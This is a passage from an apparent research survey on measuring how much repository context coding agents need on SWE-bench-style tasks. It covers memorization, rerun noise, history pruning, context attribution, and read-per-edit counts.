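The results on SWE-Explore's easier tasks may be a sign of memorization. When Zhang and colleagues showed models 25% of the core context instead of none, the resolve rate fell, especially for GPT-5.4. They suggest that a model with no code relies on what it remembers about the issue, while a model with a fragment of the code tries to make sense of incomplete evidence. The drop didn't appear on the harder tasks. Misleading fragments could also cause it without any memorization, as in the Django issue.

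In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models for memorization by giving them only a repository's name and an issue's text, then asking them to name a file that needed to change. OpenAI's o3 did so correctly for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and for 70% of those whose issues didn't mention file paths or import statements.

On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including pandas and PyTorch, no model exceeded 53% accuracy. Those projects may be harder to guess, but accuracy was also lower on more recent issues from the SWE-bench projects, at 50–68% across the models, compared with 60–76% on SWE-bench Verified. In another test, where the models saw only the code that came before each change, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one of the developers' changes word for word in 31.6% of tasks.

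Some of this knowledge is general familiarity with a project rather than memory of a particular fix. The difference hardly matters for an ablation, because the agent can use either kind instead of reading the material.

An agent can read less when it is familiar with the code, and renaming the code shows how much less. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, renamed files, functions and classes in SWE-bench Verified, reordered definitions, rewrote some code without changing what it did, and reworded the issues. GPT-5.4-mini's resolve rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and its average number of actions rose from 11 to 20. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's resolve rate fell from 72.8% to 66.8%, and its average number of actions rose from 46 to 100. Over 80% of the extra actions were exploration.

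In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, yet submitted the same patch. A count of necessary reading based on the first run would be far too low for an agent that didn't know Django.

The new names might also have made the code harder to understand. To check, the team used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.3% of them (19 tasks) with either set of names and took only 8% more actions with the new ones. This supports the memorization explanation, although with so few resolved tasks, the check could have missed a moderate effect.

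Memorized patches don't account for most successes in at least one leading system. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested the TRAE scaffold with the model Doubao-Seed before and after removing tasks whose patches the model had probably seen. The system resolved 394 of the original 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 left after the removal (74.7%). Part of this small drop may be due to the remaining tasks being harder on average.

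A model can also do well without repository code when the issue contains the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4, in which 32.67% of the issue descriptions included the complete solution. Those tasks didn't require the context, but only because the person who reported the bug had already worked out the fix.

Researchers can reduce both problems by using recent issues, renaming the code, and excluding issues that give away the solution. Results from familiar repositories alone are weak evidence that an agent could skip reading the code on an unfamiliar project.

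### How many reruns a small effect takes

When Sam-Bodden reran the version with deleted surroundings, the number of resolved tasks fell only from 25 to 23, but six tasks (about 9%) changed outcome. Four went from success to failure and two from failure to success. Because so few tasks changed, the 95% confidence interval for the share that changed is wide, from about 4% to 17%.

If 9% of outcomes change between identical runs, two runs on 500 tasks would differ on about 45 of them. The difference in the number of tasks each solved would have a standard deviation of √45, or nearly seven. Chance could therefore easily explain the losses of four to eight tasks when Jia and colleagues removed all the retrieved context. It could also explain Qwen3-Coder-Next's gain of ten tasks with compressed context, but the gains of 23 for GPT-5.2 and 22 for DeepSeek-V3.2 are too large for rerun noise alone.

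Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for such comparisons. A success rate p measured over n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two separate sets of runs, the squared errors add together. If researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs they need for each version is about

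n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a change from 50% to 55%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,600 runs per version. A 10-point change would need about 400, because doubling the effect cuts the number of runs to about a quarter.

Running both versions on the same tasks is more efficient because tasks that are easy or hard under both versions don't add noise. The number of tasks needed then depends on how often the two versions have different outcomes. In Sam-Bodden's experiment, whole files and skeletons gave different results on ten of the 70 tasks, or 14%. At that rate, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 440 tasks. With 70 tasks, only differences of about 12 points or more would be likely to show up, and the largest gap in the experiment was 8.6 points.

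Agents that choose their own actions are noisy too. Across the 12 configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero didn't eliminate the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks, and a 1-point gain about 36.

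Some newer models' scores may vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran a web development benchmark three times for several models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had standard deviations of about 0.025, while Fable 5's had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Three runs give a rough estimate, but the difference suggests that researchers should measure noise separately for each model.

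Large benchmarks make these numbers manageable only for questions about averages, such as whether skeletons help across many tasks. To find out which of the nine files in the export run were necessary, researchers would have to rerun that one issue many times. Detecting 5-point effects would take 1,600 runs with all nine files and another 1,600 for each file removed, or 16,000 in total. This still wouldn't test whether some files can replace each other.

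## Pruning an agent's history while it works

In the ablations so far, the model usually had only the context the researchers gave it. Researchers can also remove material during an ordinary run and let the agent continue. If a program deletes `pager.py` from the history of the export run, the agent can open the file again and still submit a correct patch. It would then be wrong to conclude from the correct patch that the agent didn't need the file, so this kind of test must count extra steps and repeated reads as well as resolved tasks.

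### Filtering output before the agent sees it

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts a small model between the agent and its file-reading commands. When the agent opens or searches a file, it can attach a question, such as "How does this function number its pages?" for `pager.py`.

The small model gives every token in the output a relevance score, based on the question and the surrounding code. A program averages the scores within each line and keeps only the lines whose average is above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a line of three tokens that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would stay, because its average is 0.6. If the agent attaches no question, it receives the whole output.

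The filter was trained on 61,184 examples in which a larger model had written a question about some code and marked the relevant lines. It therefore learned that model's judgement of relevance, and nobody tested whether a fix would work without the dropped lines. Still, unlike labels taken from the finished patch, the filter's choices depend on what the agent wanted to know at the time, but the agent may never see a line it didn't know to ask about.

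Wang and colleagues tested the filter in mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Filter | Tasks resolved | Average steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 353 | 51.0 | 911,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 360 | 41.7 | 701,000 |
| GLM-4.6 | Off | 277 | 49.3 | 791,000 |
| GLM-4.6 | On | 283 | 36.6 | 488,000 |

The gains of six and seven tasks are within ordinary run-to-run noise. The token savings of 23% and 38% came mostly from shorter runs, so they don't measure how much of the output was surplus. Tokens per step fell only 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from about 17,900 without the filter to 16,800 with it, and 17% for GLM-4.6.

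Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter runs to more focused context. But in their comparison on 50 tasks, every compression method cut the average run from 52 steps to between 40 and 44, including methods that hurt performance. The method with the shortest runs retrieved chunks of code by similarity and resolved 25 tasks, compared with 31 without compression and 32 with SWE-Pruner. An agent can evidently stop earlier because it has lost information it needed.

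Filtering can also make an agent take more steps. When GLM-4.6, running in OpenHands, answered questions about three repositories, the filter cut its token use by 29–54% but increased its steps by 29–41%. Wang and colleagues found that the model explored more files before answering. Its answers scored the same on one repository and slightly lower on the other two.

### Removing what the agent has already read

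Another approach shortens older parts of the history and leaves new output unchanged. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, read 100 trajectories from the Trae Agent scaffold and found three kinds of removable material. Useless material, such as a list of cache files, is irrelevant to the task. Redundant material repeats something already in the history, as when an editing tool prints back the code the agent has just written. Expired material mattered for an earlier step but no longer does. For example, an agent may open each file that mentions a symbol until it finds the faulty one, after which it usually no longer needs the others.

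AgentDiet uses a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, to prune an agent's history. In an earlier design, the agent was meant to erase parts of its own history with a tool, but Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ignored the tool and carried on with the task. In AgentDiet, GPT-5 mini checks the step two places back after each new step and, if that older step is longer than 500 tokens, replaces the unneeded text with a short note. In one case, it cut a test log from 1,995 tokens to 259 by dropping the list of passing tests and keeping the one failure.

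The evaluation used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 300 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers seven other programming languages. The cost column includes the price of running GPT-5 mini.

| Tasks and model | Resolve rate, before and after | Average steps, before and after | Input tokens saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.5%, 66.5% | 39.6, 40.0 | 40% | 21% |
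| Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5%, 52.0% | 38.0, 37.4 | 41% | 26% |
| Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.0%, 39.0% | 70.4, 70.5 | 40% | 27% |
| Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.7%, 22.7% | 57.2, 43.9 | 60% | 36% |

In three of the four rows, neither the resolve rate nor the number of steps changed much, so the agent probably did little extra work to recover what it had lost. The number of steps fell in the last row because Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat invalid tool calls when its history grew long. With AgentDiet, 26 runs hit the 100-step limit, down from 66.

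Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, used a simpler rule that involves no judgement of relevance. Their program replaces every tool output older than the last ten steps with a placeholder, and keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands. They tested it in SWE-agent on all of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Resolve rate with full history | Resolve rate with masking | Cost saved |
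|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 57% |

Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that masking saves money without a significant loss of performance, but the four-point loss in the last row is significant by their own test (p = 0.04). One borderline result in five comparisons could be chance. The ten-step window also did not work for OpenHands, where performance fell drastically until they widened it to 58 steps. They suggest that OpenHands needs a longer window because it keeps failed commands in the history, whereas SWE-agent removes them. How soon an output can safely be deleted therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the task.

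### Counting what the agent reads again

Xiao and colleagues also tried two crude forms of deletion on the same long, older steps, removing either all of the text or a random 75% of it. In October 2026, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues ran similar tests on the same 100 tasks in Trae Agent, using the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash (*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*).

| Removed after two steps | Claude 4 Sonnet: resolved | Claude 4 Sonnet: average steps | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: resolved | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: median steps |
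|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 39.7 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Waste chosen by GPT-5 mini | 65 | 38.9 | – | – |
| Random 75% | 64 | 45.0 | 60 | 200 (the limit) |
| Everything | 58 | 45.4 | 43 | 200 (the limit) |

With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent solved only one fewer task when a random three quarters of the text was deleted, but its runs were 13% longer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra length to tool calls the agent made to recover missing information, so the result doesn't show that the deleted text was unnecessary. Random deletion differed from GPT-5 mini's selection only in the number of steps the agent took.

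The losses with DeepSeek-V4-Flash were much larger, perhaps partly because the newer experiment deleted text from every older step, while Xiao and colleagues spared steps under 500 tokens. The step limits also differed, at 200 and 50 respectively.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tried 21 deletion rules in each of two scaffolds, always keeping the last two steps. The number of resolved tasks did not fall significantly in 37 of the 42 comparisons, though with 100 tasks even a loss of five could go undetected. Runs became significantly longer in 21 comparisons, all of them involving deleted tool output. Deleting only the agent's reasoning did not significantly lengthen runs, but it also removed far less text.

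They then measured re-reading directly, counting a read as a repeat if at least 80% of its distinct lines had already appeared in an earlier read. With nothing deleted, 19% of reads in mini-SWE-agent and 9% in Trae Agent were repeats. Deleting every older step in full multiplied those rates by 2.4 and 7.5, respectively.

Some rules deleted a random selection of whole outputs, which allows a fairer comparison because the kept and deleted outputs should otherwise be alike. In Trae Agent, the model reopened 7–9% of the file contents that stayed in its history and 21–37% of those that the program had deleted. In mini-SWE-agent, the ranges were 8–12% and 17–23%. The difference is good evidence that the agent still had a use for some of the deleted material. The deleted outputs it never reopened are harder to interpret, because the agent may have finished with them, already noted what it needed,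 or gone on without them and failed.

Money saved is a worse guide than re-reading to how much context a task needs, because it depends on how providers charge. Many give a large discount on text the model has already processed, and changing an old step cancels the discount for everything after it. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimated that, with a 90% discount, pruning was not cheaper than leaving the history intact in any of 42 comparisons, although it used fewer tokens in 31. AgentDiet saved money even with such discounts, perhaps because it changes only long steps.

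### Expired or never needed

Varying when the deletion happens can separate material that the agent never needed from material that it needed and then finished with. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted all tool output either two steps after it arrived or before the agent could see it. These are the tasks resolved out of 100:

| Tool output deleted | mini-SWE-agent | Trae Agent |
|---|---|---|
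| Never | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| After two steps | 69 | 70 |
| Before the agent sees it | 14 | 0 |

The last row shows that agents do need tool output. Most of the output's value lay in the first two steps after it arrived, when the agent could act on it or write down what it had learned. The second row overstates how quickly output stops being useful, because the agents made up for some of the loss by re-reading, and median runs were 19% longer in mini-SWE-agent and 73% longer in Trae Agent. The 14 tasks that mini-SWE-agent resolved without seeing any tool output probably had detailed issue descriptions or fixes that the model remembered from training.

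In the export run, the agent might read `pager.py`, note that page numbers start at zero, and never look at the file again. Suppose each of the nine files is 2,000 tokens long. Once the agent has made its edit, a program could perhaps delete all 18,000 tokens without harm, but the agent needed three of the files, or 6,000 tokens, to do the task. At most 12,000 tokens were unnecessary, and fewer if the agent had good reason to check some of the other six files.

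The material a program could delete without harm is thus an upper bound on waste, not an estimate of it, because it includes everything the agent used and then finished with. The amount a particular tool deletes is not an upper bound, since the tool may miss some waste. AgentDiet, for example, leaves short steps unchanged.

Savings in input tokens are an even worse measure of unnecessary reading, because a file's tokens are counted again each time the model processes them. If an agent opens a file at step 5 of a 30-step run, deleting it from the history after step 7 saves 23 of the 25 later passes over it (92%), even if the fix depended on that file.

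*TraceLite* (2026) reports that 41.75% of tool outputs overlap with at least one other output in the same trajectory. A few shared lines count as an overlap, so the share of repeated text could be much smaller.

### Context attribution

Researchers can use context attribution to measure how much each piece of the history contributed to something the agent has already written, without continuing the run. This takes less compute than an ablation because the model only calculates the probability of an existing output, in a single pass, instead of redoing the task.

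Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a widely used method for question answering and summarization. It divides the context into pieces, usually sentences, and deletes a random half or so of them. The model then calculates the probability p of its original response given what is left. After repeating this with other random selections, the method fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

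where vᵢ is 1 if piece i was present and 0 if it was absent. The left side is the log-odds of the response, and the weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of piece i. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98.

The saving depends on sparsity, the assumption that only a few pieces matter. The fitting procedure, called the lasso, pushes the weights of the other pieces to zero. If a response drew a little from each of 98 sentences, 32 deletions would be too few to tell their effects apart.

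The formula also assumes that contributions add up, which fails when pieces can replace each other. Suppose the log-odds of the correct edit are 4 if at least one of `test_export.py` and the older exporter is present, and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the lasso's shrinkage, the best fit gives each file a weight of 2. This is better than deleting one file at a time, which would give both a score of zero. But the formula predicts that removing either file alone would lower the log-odds by 2, when it would change nothing.

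A high weight doesn't show that a piece of context was useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that their method should identify a passage the model misread, because that passage caused the mistaken answer. In a coding run, a misleading function could have the highest weight. The method also tracks the probability of one exact output, so deleting a file could make the original patch unlikely without making the model any less able to write a different patch that works.

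### Attribution over a long run

An agent's history also contains its own notes and edits, which can preserve information after its source is gone. If the agent has noted that page numbers start at zero, deleting `pager.py` may hardly change the probability of the final edit. The file would then get a weight near zero, even though the note came from it. Attribution therefore has the same problem with expired material as pruning does.

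Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the history in order, one piece at a time, and score each piece by how much adding it changes the log-probability of the final action. If the log-probability is −12 before the agent reads `pager.py`, −5 after it, and −1 after the note, the file scores 7 and the note 4, so the file keeps its credit. But if two files contain the same information, the one the agent read first gets most of the credit. Qian and colleagues demonstrated the method on only eight trajectories, which they constructed for the purpose.

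A larger test suggests that attribution on agents is still unreliable. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions in customer service and other tool-using tasks, each with one labelled source in the agent's history. ContextCite ranked that source first in 37–42% of cases, and deleting one piece of the history at a time ranked it first in 32–45%.

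Those results may understate what the methods can do. The main test used actions by GPT-4.1, whose internal workings are not public, so three small open models calculated the probabilities in its place. *AttriBoT* (2024) had already found that smaller substitutes give less faithful attributions. The labels also depend on which question is asked about an action. When an agent cancels a reservation, a policy explains why it was allowed to, while the customer's message supplies the reservation number, and a method that gives each piece a single score can't represent both.

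The saving in computation can also disappear. Liu and colleagues ran ContextCite with 64 passes per question, but deleting one piece at a time took only 41 passes on average because the histories had few pieces. ContextCite's random deletion saves computation only when a history has more pieces than the number of passes ContextCite uses.

Explaining every action in a 40-step run by deleting each earlier step in turn would take 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 passes, and the number grows with roughly the square of the run's length. Those 780 passes are still far less work than the 16,000 complete runs needed to test nine files for small effects on success. But they would show only which steps made each action more likely, and a step can make an action more likely without making the patch more likely to work.

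## Counting reads and comparing them with edits

Counting how often an agent reads and edits requires only its trajectory, while ablation and attribution require many extra runs or model passes. Counts are therefore the easiest evidence about gathering to collect, and probably the most common. However, they don't show how much of the reading was necessary, and they can change several-fold depending on how a read is defined.

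### Four common counts

Suppose the agent in the export run makes one tool call per step: a search, nine file reads, an edit, a test run and the submission. Each file is 2,000 tokens long, and the rest of the trajectory adds 6,000 tokens.

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file changed | 9/1 | 9 |
| Read calls per edit call | 9/1 | 9 |
| Steps before the first edit | 1 search + 9 reads | 10 of 13 |
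| Reading's share of tokens | 18,000/24,000 | 75% |

Both ratios depend on the editing as much as on the reading. If the agent needs three attempts to get the line in `export.py` right, reads per edit falls from 9 to 3, although the agent has read the same material. If the fix changes a name in all nine files, files read per file changed falls to 1. Both ratios therefore tend to be high for a subtle bug with a one-line fix and low for a routine change across many files.

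SWE-Pruner (Wang et al.) reports that reading accounts for 76.1% of an agent's tokens. This makes reading the obvious place to look for savings, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that reading the task required. It also depends on whether each token counts once or every time the model processes it.

### What counts as a read

In a longer version of the export run, the agent lists a folder of 40 files and runs a search that shows matching lines from 12 of them. It then opens nine files from the folder, including five from the search results. It reads `export.py` in two halves and `pager.py` twice, then makes one edit.

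| What counts as a read | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| Each file the agent opened, counted once | 9 |
| Each call that opened a file | 11 |
| Each file with any contents on display, counted once | 16 |
| Each file whose name or contents appeared | 40 |

*REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that gives 16, and states it more clearly than most papers state theirs. A file counts once if a command showed the agent any of its contents, including through a search. Files that only appeared in a directory listing don't count, nor do temporary files, logs, patch files or version-control records. The main weakness of this rule is that a file counts the same whether the agent saw one matching line or all of it.

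Li and colleagues applied the rule to eight models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The models accessed 4.77 files per task on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed 17.32 and no other model accessed more than 4.66. Without Gemini, the average is 2.97. Frequent broad searches that print lines from many files could produce such a gap even if Gemini opened few files in full.

Researchers also have to decide which commands count as reads. For example, `sed` can print a range of lines or change them. Li and colleagues count it as a read when it prints. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) grouped tools by name to compare agents, and put `sed` with the editing tools. Under that grouping, an agent that prints code with `sed` would seem to edit a lot and read little. The choice could matter even more for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which Badertdinov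 and Golubev found often reads this way.

Subagents are another source of error. In Claude Code, the main agent can delegate exploration of the repository to a subagent, a second model that returns its findings. If a subagent reads eight of the nine files and the main agent reads only `export.py`, a count based on the main agent's log gives one read instead of nine.

A unit of work that suits one agent may not suit another. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) first classified tasks as easy or hard by the number of turns an agent took. Codex records one completed turn per session however much it does, so the program classed every Codex task as trivial. Eight of the tasks it dropped had taken between 18 and 51 tool calls.

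### Where "8 to 12 times" comes from

Kim and colleagues write that agents inspect 8 to 12 times more files than necessary, where the necessary files are only those that the reference patch changed. Even with that definition, dividing the published average number of files viewed by the average number a patch changes, 1.4, gives a ratio below 8.

| Scaffold | Files viewed | Search precision | 1 / precision | Files viewed / files changed |
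|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 8.2 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| OpenHands | 9.5 | 0.08 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| LiveSWEAgent | 7.8 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

The claimed ratio matches the reciprocal of precision. So does the ratio in the related claim that agents inspect 17 to 25 times more functions than necessary, since precision for functions was 0.04 to 0.06.

The two calculations differ because precision counts only the changed files that the agent found. Suppose a fix changes two files, and an agent views ten files but finds only one of the two. It has viewed five files per changed file, but its precision is 1/10, and the reciprocal is 10. Missing a changed file therefore raises the reciprocal, just as extra reading would.

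Agents found 72–78% of the changed files on average. Dividing by only the changed files they found, instead of all the changed files, raises the ratios to about 7.5 for SWE-agent, 9.2 for OpenHands and 7.7 for LiveSWEAgent. The rest of the gap depends on how precision varies from run to run, which the averages don't show.

The agents in these runs viewed about six files for each file they changed, but some of the five they left unchanged may still have been needed. Dividing the number of files viewed by the four files per task that ContextBench's experts marked as needed gives a ratio of only about two. The true ratio for SWE-bench Verified is probably higher, because ContextBench favours tasks that need more context.

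### Do successful runs read more or less?

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) studied ten older agents, with models from GPT-4 to Claude 4. It found that successful runs devoted a larger share of their actions to browsing, but that for most models, accessing more files beyond a certain point was a sign that the agent was struggling.

These findings are compatible. A successful run might contain six reads and two edits, while a failed one contains ten of each. The failed run has more reads in total, but they make up a smaller share of its reads and edits combined. In Oderinwale's data, runs with long series of edits failed more often. Claude 3.5 solved 26% of tasks when it never made five edits in a row, and 11% when it did.

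However, the evidence for the tipping point is weaker than the claim, because the chart behind it plots the pass rate against the number of files the agent changed, not the number it read. An agent may edit many files because it is guessing or because the task affects many files, and we can infer little about its reading in either case.

Oderinwale also recorded how often an agent made its first edit without any earlier search or read. These are the six general-purpose models that ran in SWE-agent:

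| Model | First edit without a search or read | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 73% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.7, with extended thinking | 0% | 50.7% |
| Claude 4 | 0% | 59.0% |

The newer models in this table are better at nearly everything, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading first on success. Some of the early edits may also have been harmless. Creating a file and then editing it was a characteristic sequence for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and an agent that starts by writing a short script to reproduce the bug doesn't need to read the project's code first.

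Newer models don't show a simple relationship between files accessed and resolve rate either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest resolve rate (78.2%) and accessed 2.24 files per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed nearly eight times as many and came third, at 70.6%.

### Harder tasks lead to more reading

A given model usually accesses fewer files when it succeeds than when it fails. GPT-5 accessed an average of 2.15 files on the tasks it resolved and 2.83 on all tasks. Its resolve rate was 65%, which implies an average of about 4.1 files on the tasks it failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 accessed 3.97 files on resolved tasks and, by the same calculation, about 6.3 on failed ones.

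The obvious explanation is that hard tasks require more reading and also fail more often. An invented set of 200 runs shows how badly this can distort a comparison:

| Tasks | Runs with little reading | Runs with much reading |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 succeed (90%) | 19 of 20 succeed (95%) |
| Hard | 5 of 20 succeed (25%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
| All | 77 of 100 succeed (77%) | 43 of 100 succeed (43%) |

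More reading is associated with a success rate 5 percentage points higher on both easy and hard tasks. In the combined data, it is associated with a rate 34 points lower, because most of the heavy reading happened on hard tasks. This is confounding, because difficulty affects both the reading and the result.

Some of Oderinwale's figures show that harder tasks take more steps even when the agent succeeds. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 averaged 20.4 steps on tasks that both it and Agentless solved. It averaged 30.7 on the 15 tasks that it solved and Agentless did not, and failure can't explain the difference because all of these runs succeeded.

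Bai and colleagues controlled for task difficulty by comparing several runs of the same task by the same model. This comparison still doesn't show whether the extra searching came first, since an agent that is already lost may search more.

Deliberately changing how much reading a task requires is more informative. Li and colleagues altered the SWE-bench Verified repositories without changing what the code did. They routed imports through chains of four extra files, renamed the file to be fixed and placed near-copies beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. They then checked that the existing tests still passed and that the developers' fix still worked.

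The average number of files accessed rose from 4.77 to 13.24, and the average resolve rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. The extra reading probably did not cause the whole drop, since the alterations also made the code harder to follow. More importantly for measuring excess, files read per file changed nearly tripled while the underlying bug stayed the same. The repositories had been built to require more reading, so the higher ratio alone does not show that the agents became wasteful.

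Some of the added exploration may still have been unproductive. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more likely to follow one search or read with another, and less likely to follow it with an edit. On separate tasks in the altered repositories, when Li and colleagues gave the models a general description of the alterations but not the solution, GPT-5's success at repairing broken import chains rose from 11.1% to 81.9%. GPT-5 could evidently do the repair once it had a description of the changes, but it had rarely been able to work out the layout by reading alone.

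### Instructions that make agents read more

Changing an agent's instructions is another way to vary how much it reads on the same task. Many projects now include an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file, which describes the repository and tells coding agents how to work in it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested these files with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. Each model attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks, both without a file and with one it had written itself. Each also attempted 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects under the same two conditions and a third, with a file written by the project's developers.

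With an instruction file, the agents searched more, read more files and ran more tests. Success hardly changed:

| Tasks and instruction file | Change in average steps | Change in success, in percentage points | p-value for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, written by the model | +2.45 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Less familiar projects, written by the model | +3.92 | −2.0 | 0.37 |
| Less familiar projects, written by developers | +3.34 | +2.4 | 0.21 |

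The model-written files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the other projects. They also didn't help agents find the code that needed changing sooner, which was one of their main purposes. Agents with a file took about as many steps to reach that code as agents without one, or more. GPT-5.1 mini was the worst case. It ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes repeatedly. This reading was unnecessary because the scaffold had already put the full text in its context.

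The rest of the added reading is harder to judge. The files also led agents to run more tests and write more files, so reading accounts for only part of the extra cost. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the advice on testing, GPT-5.2's average cost on the less familiar projects fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. The benchmark's tests also can't detect some possible benefits, such as code that follows the project's style.

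After the team deleted the projects' other documents, model-written instruction files raised the success rate by 2.7 percentage points on average for the three models tested. This suggests that much of what the files contained was normally available elsewhere in the repository.

Khatri published a smaller experiment with more repetition in July 2026. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no instruction file, three times with the full text of one in the prompt, and three times with a set of short documents it could consult when it chose.

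| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full text in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Documents to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The number of tool calls didn't change measurably either, and Codex averaged 32 in all three conditions. This seems to conflict with the extra activity that Gloaguen and colleagues observed, but Khatri didn't count reads separately, so more reads could have been offset by fewer calls of other kinds. The experiment was also too small to establish whether success rates differed. By Khatri's estimate, it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

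The content of the instructions probably matters more than their presence. The instructions for one of Khatri's three projects include a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the warning in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the documents to consult. The result comes from only a few tasks, but an instruction that tells an agent what to skip could plausibly reduce its work, just as advice to test thoroughly adds to it.

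### When fewer reads are the complaint

Kim and colleagues consider viewing about six files for every file changed to be substantial over-exploration. In April 2026, a widely reported complaint about Claude Code treated 6.6 reads per edit as the sign of a careful engineer, and the drop from that level as evidence that the tool had gotten worse.

The complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Fortune (2026) reported that other heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions over the tool's performance. The analysis behind the complaint also appears in benvanik's (2026) post *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude itself produced the analysis from 234,760 tool calls in the logs of four projects.

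| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Reads, share of tool calls | Edits, share of tool calls | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 46.5% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 37.7% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 31.0% | 15.4% | 33.7% |

benvanik's post describes the fall from 6.6 to 2.0 as a 70% reduction in research before making changes. But reading's share of tool calls fell by only a third, while the share of edits more than doubled. If edits had stayed at 7.1% of calls, the ratio would have fallen only to 4.4. More of the decline therefore came from additional editing than from reduced reading.

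The work also changed over the same weeks. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March, there were five to ten or more sessions across ten projects, and subagents made 26% of that month's requests. The early period is a small baseline. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of its edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 in the last period. A few large tasks that needed a lot of reading could have raised the early ratio considerably.

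benvanik's post blames a reduction in the model's thinking, which it links to an update that hid the thinking from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display. He named two other changes that did affect how much the model thought. On 9 February, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, the model began deciding for itself how long to think. On 3 March, the default effort setting dropped to medium. He didn't address the ratio of reads to edits.

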